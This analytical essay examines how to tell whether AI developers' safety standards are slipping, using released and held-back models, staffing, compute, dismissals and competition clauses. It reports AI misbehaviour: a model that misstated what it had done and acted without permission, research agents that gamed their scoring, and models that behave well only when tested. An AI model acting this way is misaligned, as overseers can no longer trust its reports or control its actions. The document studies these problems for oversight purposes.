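GPT-6.1 Astra was better than OpenAI's earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, that it did worse than its predecessor in two areas. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

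OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra shows that poor results on alignment tests can stop a valuable product, which Zeff describes as rare. It doesn't show that OpenAI raised its standard. GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra on these tests, so a standard unchanged since early September could have allowed the release of the older model but not the newer one. Better evidence of tightening would be a company holding back a model that did no worse than one it had already released.

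OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about seven weeks after it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. If the new model is largely a repaired version of the cancelled one, the cancellation was in effect a short delay, which can be enough if it fixes the problem. Comparing GPT-6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra on the same tests of deception and unauthorised action would show whether it did. The delay fixed the problem if GPT-6.2 Astra did at least as well as GPT-6 Astra on both kinds of test. If it did no better than GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI accepted behaviour in November that it had rejected in September.

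Anthropic was more explicit about raising its requirements. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the next generation of models would need "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". No incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic may extend it in January. However, the next generation will presumably be more capable too. If the danger grows as fast as the safeguards improve, the standard stays level relative to risk, which would still be evidence against erosion.

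Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But when the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay, its median estimate was that dangerous capabilities would arrive only 2 to 3 days later, though the group thinks this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect is small in the model because the delay holds up one training run while the rest of the company's research continues.

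Both figures can be right, since one concerns Anthropic's commercial lead and the other concerns the pace of AI progress. One of the main purposes of the delay was to make the model's weights harder to steal, and neither figure measures whether they will be harder to steal in January than in November. A small effect on AI progress is a good reason to doubt that the delay makes the world much safer, but the delay could still be a sign of Anthropic's standards.

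A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and be moving its computing power to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter thought a false claim this public would probably provoke a whistleblower. Embedded assessors, external evaluators who work inside a developer with employee-like access, could settle the matter by checking whether Anthropic's earlier plans had a November start date. Anthropic already hosts such assessors from METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, according to Johnson.

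Anthropic also promised not to use each model that advances the frontier for research on making future models more capable until 14 days after training it. It calls this an experiment. Lifland reports that following the rule as AI automates more of AI research would delay the full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that the 14-day rule would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's own forecasting model, so the two estimates are not independent. In their analysis, the delay is limited because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

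Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow down to 85. Anthropic's pacing rule is probably better tracked as a written commitment than as a hold, because it applies to every frontier model regardless of test results and so doesn't show how Anthropic judges any particular one.

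### When more holds mean a lower standard

A developer may hold back more models because it has become stricter or because its models have become more dangerous. In the second case, the number held back can rise even while the developer's standard falls. In the invented example below, a group of developers runs the same safety test on 20 models a year and sorts them by how often they fail it.

| Failures on the test | Year 1: held | Year 2: held |
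|---|---|---|
| Few | 0 of 10 (0%) | 0 of 4 (0%) |
| Some | 4 of 8 (50%) | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| Many | 2 of 2 (100%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| All models | 6 of 20 (30%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |

Developers loosened their standards in the second year, even though the overall share of models they held back rose from 30% to 40%. They were half as likely as in the first year to hold back a model with some failures, and they released two models with many failures, up from none. The overall share rose only because many more models did badly on the test.

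The mortgage researchers' method corrects for this. At the first year's rates, developers would have held back none of the second year's 4 safest models, 4 of the 8 in the middle and all 8 of the least safe. That is 12 of the 20 models, or 60%. They actually held back 40%, so the estimated loosening is 20 percentage points.

The correction depends on the test. If newer models recognise the test and behave well only while taking it, some of the worst models will end up in the safest group, and the developers will look stricter than they are. The models must also have taken the same test, which is unlikely if each developer designs its own. An external evaluator that tests every developer's models in the same way would be a better source of results.

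Two models held back in the first year are too few to establish that developers always hold back models with many failures. Until there are more data, it makes sense to compare each held model with the most similar one that the same developer released. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra are an obvious pair, and their results are consistent with a standard that stayed the same.

### The evidence a developer accepts

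A developer can also lower its standard by accepting weaker evidence that a model is safe enough to release. That evidence might be a fixed test score, the judgement of experts who have studied the model, or a survey of the developer's own staff. With a fixed test score, for example, a developer might decide in advance that a model needs stronger safeguards if it completes more than half of a set of research tasks.

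A fixed score leaves the least room for argument, but it stops being useful once models pass the test easily. In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. According to the model's system card, most of the automated tests of this ability had become too easy for it, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. None of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better supporting tools.

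An advantage of the survey was that the staff knew what the job involved, whereas most automated tests consist of short, artificial tasks. But it covered only 16 people. If 17% of all staff had believed the model could replace a junior colleague, there would still have been about a 5% chance that none of 16 randomly chosen employees believed it. Employees also have an interest in the answer, since a "yes" could delay a product they helped build, and they may own shares in the company.

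In May 2025, Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed the stricter ASL-3 safeguards against biological weapons, so it applied them as a precaution. When its tests could no longer rule out that Opus 4.6 had crossed the research threshold, it relied on softer evidence to conclude that the model had not. The two cases involve different dangers, and Anthropic did publish a report on Opus 4.6's sabotage risk. But how a developer acts when its tests are inconclusive is a telling sign of its safety standard, and in this respect the Opus 4.6 decision was less cautious.

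The survey question lost its importance when Anthropic replaced the threshold 19 days after releasing Opus 4.6. For later models, Anthropic has used other evidence, such as the comparison of Claude Opus 5 with Claude Fable 5 and METR's test results for Claude Fable 5.1. Outside results like METR's are harder to dismiss than a staff survey. But the current threshold, a dramatic acceleration in overall AI progress, is hard to measure with a fixed test, so Anthropic will probably continue to rely heavily on judgement.

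OpenAI judged GPT-6.1 Astra inadequate partly because it did worse than its predecessor. But if a developer only requires each model to be about as safe as the last, a single bad release lowers the standard for every later one. Several small declines, each too slight to stop a release, would have the same effect. Researchers should therefore compare each new model with a fixed older one as well as with its predecessor.

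Researchers could record the main evidence a developer used to rule out each capability threshold, then use the share ruled out with a fixed test as an indicator. If a developer used fixed tests for six of eight thresholds one year and three of eight the next (invented figures), the share would fall from 75% to about 38%. The fall might reflect laxer standards or tests that have become too easy, so the record should also include whether the developer strengthened its safeguards when a test stopped working.

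The kinds of evidence can't be strictly ranked, since a careful expert is more reliable than a test that almost any model can pass. It matters more whether the developer decided beforehand which result would stop the release. A staff survey would be much more convincing if the company had announced, before asking anyone, how many of the 16 staff would have to answer "yes" for the model to cross the threshold.

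## Measuring the staff and computing power given to safety

A developer needs people and computing power to find out whether a model is safe, and it usually commits both months before a release. A cut in either could therefore give an earlier warning than a short testing window or a late system card. But no large AI developer publishes enough figures to calculate what share of its staff or computing power goes to safety. Headcounts are also becoming less informative because AI agents now do some of the research.

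### Twice the staff, half the ratio

Three ratios are worth calculating:

- safety staff as a share of all technical staff
- safety staff per major release
- safety work's share of the company's computing power

They can point in opposite directions, as in this example, where every figure is invented.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | 100 | 200 |
| All technical staff | 1,000 | 4,000 |
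| Major releases | 2 | 8 |
| Computing power used, in units | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Computing power used for safety | 50 | 800 |
| **Safety staff as a share of technical staff** | 10% | 5% |
| **Safety staff per release** | 50 | 25 |
| **Safety share of computing power** | 5% | 8% |

The company could truthfully announce that it had doubled its safety staff, while a critic could point out that the number of safety staff per release had halved. The figures for computing power are favourable to the company.

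Staff per release bears most directly on testing, since half as many people now work on each model. This matters less if most of the eight releases are minor updates. Safety's share of technical staff is a rougher guide because the total includes people who build apps and billing systems. Hiring 2,000 of them would lower the ratio without making any model more dangerous. Some safety work also serves many models at once, so a single filter that blocks requests for help with weapons may protect all eight. A fall in either ratio is therefore a reason to check whether evaluators are finishing fewer of their planned tests, but it doesn't prove that safety standards have fallen.

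### What developers reveal about their safety teams

The closest thing to official figures comes from a company survey published with the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which grades AI companies on their safety practices. Companies are supposed to give the approximate number of full-time researchers and engineers on teams that work mainly on technical safety research, counting each person once. The table combines answers from the July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026 editions of the index.

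| Developer | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Mentions teams, no number | Names teams, no number | Names teams, no number |
| Anthropic | No number | Names teams, no number | Names teams, no number |
| Google DeepMind | No number | No number | No number |
| Meta | No number | No number | Names teams, no number |
| xAI | 4 | No number | No number |
| Z.ai, formerly Zhipu | Confidential | 20 to 30 | 10+ |

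DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, which the 2026 index also covers, did not answer that year's survey. There is no reliable count of safety staff for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta, and no reliable ratio for any developer.

The few numbers that exist are hard to compare. Z.ai's two answers, given seven months apart, counted different teams, so the apparent drop of half or more in its safety staff may not be real. The December answer included the post-training team, which adapts models after the first stage of training and presumably does much besides safety. The July answer covered only a "Safety Center", and its figure of "10+" could mean 25. In July 2025, xAI reported three people in one team and one in another. A year later, the institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there, but xAI hadn't answered that survey, so its headcount may not have changed.

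Lists of safety teams don't show how many staff or how much computing power a developer gives to safety. OpenAI named seven safety groups and projects in December 2025 and eight in July 2026, but it had set up the addition, Preparedness, in 2023.

Job advertisements and online profiles could in principle show how many people work on safety, but there is no reliable count by developer based on either. Advertisements show vacancies, including those that open because somebody left. Profiles depend on how people describe themselves, and several developers give most of their researchers the same title, "member of technical staff".

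### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. The company promised to use 20% of the computing power it had secured by then for this work. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into broader research, according to Goldman (2024).

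Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never kept the promise. They said leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and that its total budget never came close to 20%. In April 2026, Tech Brew summarised a New Yorker investigation that put the team's share at 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

The pledge was also vague. According to Quartz, one person complained that OpenAI never made clear whether it meant 20% each year for four years or 5% a year for four years. If OpenAI had secured a hypothetical 100 units of computing power a year by July 2023, the team would get 20 units a year on the first reading and 5 on the second. Because the pledge covered only computing power OpenAI had already secured, neither amount would increase as the company acquired more. If OpenAI used 1,000 units a year by 2026, those amounts would be 2% and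 0.5% of the total.

The reported 1% to 2% is therefore not directly comparable with the promised 20%. On the less generous reading, the team should have had 5 units. Those 5 units would be 2% of OpenAI's computing power only if the total had grown to 250 units during the ten months the team existed. Growth that fast is possible, but it wouldn't explain why OpenAI's leaders kept refusing the team's requests.

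OpenAI later described the pledge as covering AI safety in general. If so, computing power used by other safety teams would count towards it, but outsiders can't check whether OpenAI met it without a published total. The refusals would have been a useful early warning if disclosed at the time, but the public learned of them after the team's leaders had resigned.

### A different 20%

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes the monitoring the company made mandatory in August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the monitoring adds about 20% only to the computing used for the work it covers, and that OpenAI doesn't plan to bill customers for it.

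The monitoring software examines a model's internal activity at every token and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of anything worrying. Constantin reports that it covers reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on any model at least as capable as Sol, and that it has covered Astra's use of tools since August 7.

The two percentages match but have different denominators. The 2023 pledge was a share of a fixed stock of computing power, while the 2026 figure is an addition to the computing power used for certain work. In an invented example, a developer uses 1,000 units a month, 300 of them on work that needs monitoring. Monitoring adds 60 units, bringing the total to 1,060, so it takes up less than 6% of the developer's computing power.

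Superalignment was supposed to discover new methods, whereas monitoring applies a method that OpenAI already has. A developer could spend heavily on monitoring and do almost no research on controlling future models, or the reverse.

Monitoring can become cheaper, just as testing can become faster, without standards falling, so its cost is a poor indicator by itself. More useful measures would be how much of the risky work the monitoring system covers, since coverage was the problem in the Hugging Face incident, and how much deliberately planted misbehaviour it catches.

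### An audited computing budget

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and have an independent auditor verify the figures. The main aim is to slow research that makes models more capable, but the same disclosures could show how much computing power goes to safety. In their illustrative example, a company spends 64% of its computing power on capabilities research, 19% on serving customers, 4% on safeguard classifiers, and 4% on other research such as safety, and leaves 7% idle. Research like Superalignment's would count as other research, and monitoring would have to be counted in a different category.

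Each company would log the chip-hours each workload uses, along with details such as who ran it and which model it involved. A company might be tempted to label capabilities research as safety research, and some work is both. For example, research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can make it safer and easier to sell.

On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that the basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would then have strong reasons to cheat. They think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all computing power, the error could exceed the entire 4% used for other research in their example. Such audits could probably detect a cut in capabilities research from 64% to 20%, but not a fall in safety research from 4% to 3%.

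### Departures and dissolved teams

Resignations are easier to observe than budgets because departing employees often announce them. The institute's July 2025 index and an August 2024 Fortune article on departing safety researchers together name 16 employees who had left OpenAI by the end of 2024, including one it had dismissed. Some gave safety as the reason. Leike wrote that safety had taken second place to "shiny products" and that Superalignment lacked computing power. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly. OpenAI also dissolved its AGI readiness team in October 2024, after its leader, Miles Brundage, left.

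Sixteen departures may not be unusual, because people change jobs often in a fast-growing industry. Interpreting the number requires knowing how many safety staff OpenAI had and how many would ordinarily leave in a year. No large developer publishes either figure, so there is no reliable base rate.

A safety team can lose an unusually large number of people in one year by chance. Suppose a team has 20 members, and each has a 15% chance of leaving in any year for ordinary reasons. On average three will leave, but six or more will leave in about 7% of years. If ten developers have teams like this, at least one team will lose six or more members in about half of all years. Real departures cluster even more, because colleagues follow one another to new jobs.

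The best comparison for the departure rate of safety researchers would be the rate among other technical staff at the same company over the same period. If 30% of safety researchers leave in a year when 12% of other researchers do, a strong job market is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Companies could publish these two percentages without revealing much about anyone's plans.

Companies with few reported departures aren't necessarily doing better. The 2025 index lists no departures or whistleblowing cases at xAI, but xAI had only four safety staff. Former employees may also be afraid to speak. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements let it cancel the vested shares of former staff who criticised it, though the company said it had never done so. Anthropic used non-disparagement agreements in some severance deals until it changed its policy in mid-2024. Public criticism may have increased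 after these changes simply because people were freer to speak.

A departure is also weak evidence about the field as a whole. Jan Hendrik Kirchner, one of the researchers on Fortune's list, now does alignment research at Anthropic, which now has the benefit of his experience. OpenAI lost that experience, including whatever he remembered of earlier mistakes, much as banks lose knowledge of the last bust when loan officers leave.

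Dissolving a safety team doesn't always reduce safety work, because the team's members and budget may continue under another name. Automating alignment research, a central part of Superalignment's plan, is one of the safety projects OpenAI now lists. A better indicator is how many of a dissolved team's members still do the same work six months later, and whether they have as much computing power.

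### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in the autumn of 2026. Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company defended the decision on October 9, calling their conduct a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation found that they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but did not publicly explain what the three had done.

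The researchers accuse OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI models' behaviour can still be monitored. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from what he shared.

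Both accounts could be partly true. A company can have a legitimate rule about confidential information and enforce it more strictly against people who cause it trouble. An independent reviewer could compare the dismissals with OpenAI's treatment of other staff who broke the same rules. Without that comparison, a tracker should record the dismissals as disputed, rather than as proof of retaliation or as ordinary discipline.

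The firings' effect on colleagues may matter more than the loss of three people. The researchers fear that OpenAI's communications about the firings have discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. If they're right, evaluators will hear less from inside the company, and fewer complaints would be a bad sign. The July 2025 index lists a similar dispute from April 2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a Superalignment researcher, said OpenAI had fired him over a memo to board members about security gaps, while the company cited a leak of confidential information.

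### When AI agents do the research

Headcount has always been easy to manipulate, because a company can call an existing product team a safety team. Automation has also made it a less reliable measure, because the amount of research now depends less on the number of researchers.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested how much safety work AI agents can do. The agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks, in small open models. Five agents worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tested them and built on one another's results. For all ten problems, the top-ranked method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen.

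For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their ideas covered seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the chips for training, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

The contest favored the agents. The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflated it. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the contest as a direct comparison. The problems also came with ready-made tests, which don't exist for many important safety questions, such as whether a model is hiding what it knows. An agent's mistakes on those questions would be harder to spot.

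Even so, the result makes safety headcounts hard to interpret. In an invented example, a developer cuts its safety staff from 100 to 80 but adds agents that do the work of 60 people. Its safety headcount falls by 20% while its capacity for safety research rises by 40%. But if agents also triple the output of its 1,000 capabilities researchers, safety research shrinks from 10% of capabilities research to less than 5%. The computing power that agents use for safety and for capabilities research would show this relative decline better than either headcount.

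People still have to check the agents' work, and that could become the main constraint. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 runs and found cheating in 2.4% of them, including attempts to resubmit an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. If each run took one person two hours to review (an invented figure), reviewing them all would take more than a year and a half of full-time work. Developers could report what share of agents' safety findings a qualified person reviews before the company relies on them. That share would fall if a company increased its agents tenfold and kept the same number of reviewers.

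### Can safety staff stop a release?

A large safety team with no power may do less good than a small one that executives have to listen to. The 2026 index recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's ability to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. The institute also found it unclear which body within Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a release without executives' agreement.

Formal authority is the easiest part to record. For each developer, a tracker could note who can block a release, who can overrule that decision, and whether the board or an external evaluator finds out when someone does. It should also note who can fire the person with the veto, since a safety chief who could be fired for using it has less power than an organisation chart shows.

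The same questions apply to a company's internal use of its models. In all three surveys, OpenAI reported that outside safety tests finished only after many of its own teams were using the model. A veto over public release would not have covered this earlier internal use.

How often developers follow their safety staff's advice is harder to find out but more informative. Developers could report how many times safety staff recommended a delay, restriction or cancellation, and what happened next. Suppose executives accepted seven of the safety staff's ten objections to releases one year, and both of their two objections the next. The acceptance rate would rise from 70% to 100%. The models might have become safer, or the staff might have learned to object only when they expected to win. Embedded assessors could help tell which by asking safety staff in confidence whether they had withheld any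 objections.

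## Finding out whether competition is the cause

A developer that cuts its testing window from 15 days to 8 may be hurrying to keep up with a rival, or it may have faster tools or a smaller upgrade to test. The right remedy depends on the cause. An agreement to slow down together would help if developers are cutting corners because they fear falling behind one another, but not if they have all found the same test to be useless.

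### Five other reasons to loosen a standard

If competition is responsible, we would expect developers to loosen their standards around the time of a rival's move. The change would be largest at the rival's closest competitors and would shrink when the rival slows down. The other explanations predict different patterns.

| Explanation | What it predicts that competition does not |
|---|---|
| Better testing methods | The shorter test catches as many planted flaws as the longer one |
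| New evidence about risk | Rules change only for the danger in question, even at developers with no close rival |
| Political or military pressure | The change follows a government demand and affects the uses the government cares about |
| Need for revenue | The change follows a rise in costs or precedes a sale of shares, even if no rival has released anything |
| Different models | The loosening disappears when one compares models of similar ability and risk |

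In October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between its full evaluations from three months to six. It had finished its latest round three days late and wanted to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. If better testing was the real reason, each evaluation should have become more thorough afterwards. In the same revision, Anthropic stopped automatically requiring stricter safeguards for models able to copy themselves and operate independently, because it now thought its original threshold was too low to justify them. But it also added a threshold for models that speed up AI research, which a company interested only in speed would have had little reason to do.

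Political pressure is a possible explanation for Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment in February 2026. According to Axios, the company was then in a dispute with the US government over military use of Claude. Anthropic had ruled out autonomous weapons and surveillance of people in the US, and the Pentagon responded by cutting back its use of Claude and calling the company a supply chain risk. The dispute could explain the timing of the revision, but it doesn't fit the content, because the pause commitment concerned training and release, and Anthropic did not give way on military use. Hours after the Pentagon acted, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, so a company under political pressure may also face competitive pressure.

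The need for revenue is even harder to separate from competition. A rival's release can take customers away, and a developer may then cut its testing to win them back. Revenue is a separate cause only if something else creates the need, such as more expensive chips. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists. Even if the report is right, researchers would need to know whether the decision followed a rival's move or was part of a plan to save money.

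### Removing what ordinary conditions explain

Economists have the same problem with the Federal Reserve's survey of loan officers. A bank may ease its standards because the economy is improving, which also makes customers want to borrow more, or because it has become more willing to lend in the same conditions. Bassett, Chosak and colleagues (2012), in *Changes in Bank Lending Standards and the Macroeconomy*, tried to separate these using individual answers from 68 banks between 1991 and 2012. They worked in four steps:

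1. For each bank and quarter, they calculated the share of its loans in categories where it had tightened standards, minus the share where it had eased them.
2. They estimated how this figure depended on the bank's previous change, the loan demand it reported, economic forecasts, investors' appetite for risk, and the bank's own condition, including its profits and share price.
3. They subtracted the predicted change from the reported one.
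4. They averaged the remainders across banks, giving more weight to those with more loans, and treated the result as the change in the supply of credit.

Suppose a bank eased standards on a net 30% of its loans, when 25% would be expected from conditions (both figures are invented). Conditions don't explain the remaining 5 percentage points of easing.

The raw answers suggest that banks eased credit markedly from late 2003, during the housing boom. After the correction, banks were easing about as much as conditions would predict until early 2006, when credit became unusually easy.

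Bassett and colleagues think the remainder mostly reflects banks' reassessments of risk, changes of strategy and responses to supervisors, so it doesn't measure competition. When banks ease their standards, they very often give competition from other lenders as a reason, but this comes from a separate question in the survey. The adjustment may also remove some of the effect of competition, because if banks compete hardest when the economy is growing, it would attribute easing caused by competition to growth.

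A researcher could try to predict the length of an AI developer's testing windows from each new model's risk rating and improvement over its predecessor, the automation of tests, recent incidents, government demands and the developer's finances. In an invented example, a window falls from 15 days to 8, and the researcher estimates that a smaller upgrade accounts for 3 days of the fall and automation for 2, leaving 2 unexplained. The researcher could then check whether unexplained cuts tend to happen around rivals' releases.

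The AI version should probably leave out each developer's previous change. Bassett and colleagues included it because each bank tends to keep moving in the same direction. But if developers respond to each other's cuts with a series of small cuts, controlling for earlier cuts would hide part of the effect of competition. The lack of data is a bigger problem. The bank study had 3,204 observations, while only about a dozen testing windows have a known length. With six explanatory factors, a researcher could make almost any explanation fit so few cases.

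### Why more rivals could mean less safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that suggests where to look for the effect of competition. In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random ability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest ability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds another team's success. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

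A team that cuts its precautions is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. In equilibrium, no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. If n teams know nothing about anyone's ability, including their own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. With μ = 2, e = 1 and five teams, the safety level is 2/5, so the chance of disaster is 60%. With two teams, the safety level is 1 and the chance of disaster is zero.

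The table applies the formulas to the same values of μ and e.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, 2 teams | Chance of disaster, 5 teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own ability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. It can reduce the danger only when each team knows just its own ability and ability matters much more than precautions. With μ = 10, the chance of disaster falls from about 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five. Only weak teams cut their precautions in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

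Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams are always safest when they know nothing about anyone's ability. This result concerns what teams know about ability, not precautions, so it isn't an argument against publishing safety tests. When everyone's ability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e, up to 1. Below that maximum, halving the lead halves the leader's precautions. Researchers could check real data to see whether standards fall as the gap between the top two developers narrows.

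In the model, precautions only slow a team down. Amodei argues in the second part of his pacing essay that they can also help a company compete. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that once a few have done this, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top", although he accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, adds that a reputation for safety can attract customers and protect a company after an incident.

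Amodei's evidence is mainly his own account of his company's recruiting. Customers show some sign of rewarding principle too, since Axios reports that Anthropic rose to the top of Apple's download charts after it stood up to the Pentagon. But this happened soon after the company dropped its pause commitment, so it isn't evidence that customers reward strict release rules. Competition might raise the standards that customers and recruits can see while lowering those they can't, such as the length of a testing window.

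### Rules that depend on rivals

Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen safety frameworks developers had published by October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to a model's risk relative to competitors' models.

OpenAI's 2023 framework had no competitor clause. The clause it added in April 2025 applies if another developer releases a system with "High" or "Critical" abilities without comparable safeguards. Once OpenAI has rigorously confirmed this, it may lower its own safeguards in the same area, on three conditions:

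- The change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
- OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support this.

Anthropic's terms for loosening its restrictions because of a competitor became broader over time. In 2023, it allowed this only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. From October 2024, it allowed this if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards and this posed a serious risk to the world. Since February 2026, one of its two commitments to delay highly capable models has applied only while it believes it has a "significant lead". This condition resembles the race in which everyone's ability is public, where the leader takes precautions only to the extent that its lead allows.

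Under Anthropic's policy, if a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at a similar cost, Anthropic will also make a significant effort to match it, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified in the policy that it may pause in circumstances its commitments don't cover.

The 2025 frameworks of other companies had similar terms:

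- Google DeepMind could reduce its security if its model was not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker protection.
- Meta's most serious threshold applied only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model", so an equally dangerous rival could keep Meta's model below it.
- Microsoft and Amazon measured the help a model gives to criminals against existing tools, which may include competitors' models.

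Executives have also cited competition. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer. His statement is more direct evidence than the timing of a revision, but a company may prefer blaming its rivals to admitting that a promise was too hard to keep. The clauses establish only what developers are allowed to do. An announcement by OpenAI that it was using its clause would be much stronger evidence that competition had lowered a standard in practice.

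### Can matching a rival leave total risk unchanged?

Developers defend these clauses by arguing that strict safeguards achieve little if a rival's equally dangerous model has weaker ones. If a criminal can already get help with a weapon from another company's model, refusing the same help has significant drawbacks and may prevent few attacks. Williams and Freund add that openly conditional rules are more honest than promises a company wouldn't keep. They think a company that left a strict promise in place and then relied on an exception would be tempted to understate the risk it was adding.

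Before using such a clause, a developer has to establish that the rival's model is as capable, that its safeguards are weaker, and that matching them won't increase total risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that developers can do this reliably. Anthropic was unsure even of the capabilities of its own Claude Opus 4, and rivals keep some of their safeguards secret.

Total risk can rise even if the developer is right about its rival. The risk of misuse stays the same only if criminals know about the less protected model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using two models together. The risk of accidents grows with the number of users, so a second chatbot that gives bad medical advice will harm more people. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%.

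Standards could fall suddenly if one careless developer led the others to lower their safeguards at the same time. OpenAI's clause would require the company to keep its safeguards above the careless developer's level, but it could still lower them most of the way there.

Standards could also fall in small steps. Suppose five developers each raise total risk by 3% on four occasions, judging each increase too small to matter. After these 20 increases, total risk is about 1.8 times its original level (1.03²⁰). Williams and colleagues warn that such a rise could go unnoticed unless a regulator or another body tracks the total.

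### An event study with six invented developers

To test whether competition affects practice, a researcher could compare testing windows before and after a rival's release. Suppose a company releases a much better coding model on March 1. Developers A, B and C are highly exposed to the new rival because they earn most of their money from coding tools, while D, E and F mainly serve other markets. The table shows invented figures for each developer's average testing window, in weekdays, for models it released in the six months before March 1 and the six months after.

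| Developer | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, exposed | 16 | 10 | −6 |
| B, exposed | 12 | 7 | −5 |
| C, exposed | 14 | 7 | −7 |
| **Average, exposed** | **14** | **8** | **−6** |
| D, less exposed | 13 | 11 | −2 |
| E, less exposed | 10 | 9 | −1 |
| F, less exposed | 16 | 13 | −3 |
| **Average, less exposed** | **13** | **11** | **−2** |

The difference-in-differences is the change among exposed developers minus the change among the others: (8 − 14) − (11 − 13) = −4 days. Windows shrank by 2 days even where the rival posed little threat, perhaps because everyone's tools improved. Subtracting those 2 days from the exposed developers' 6-day drop leaves 4 days that the rival's release might explain.

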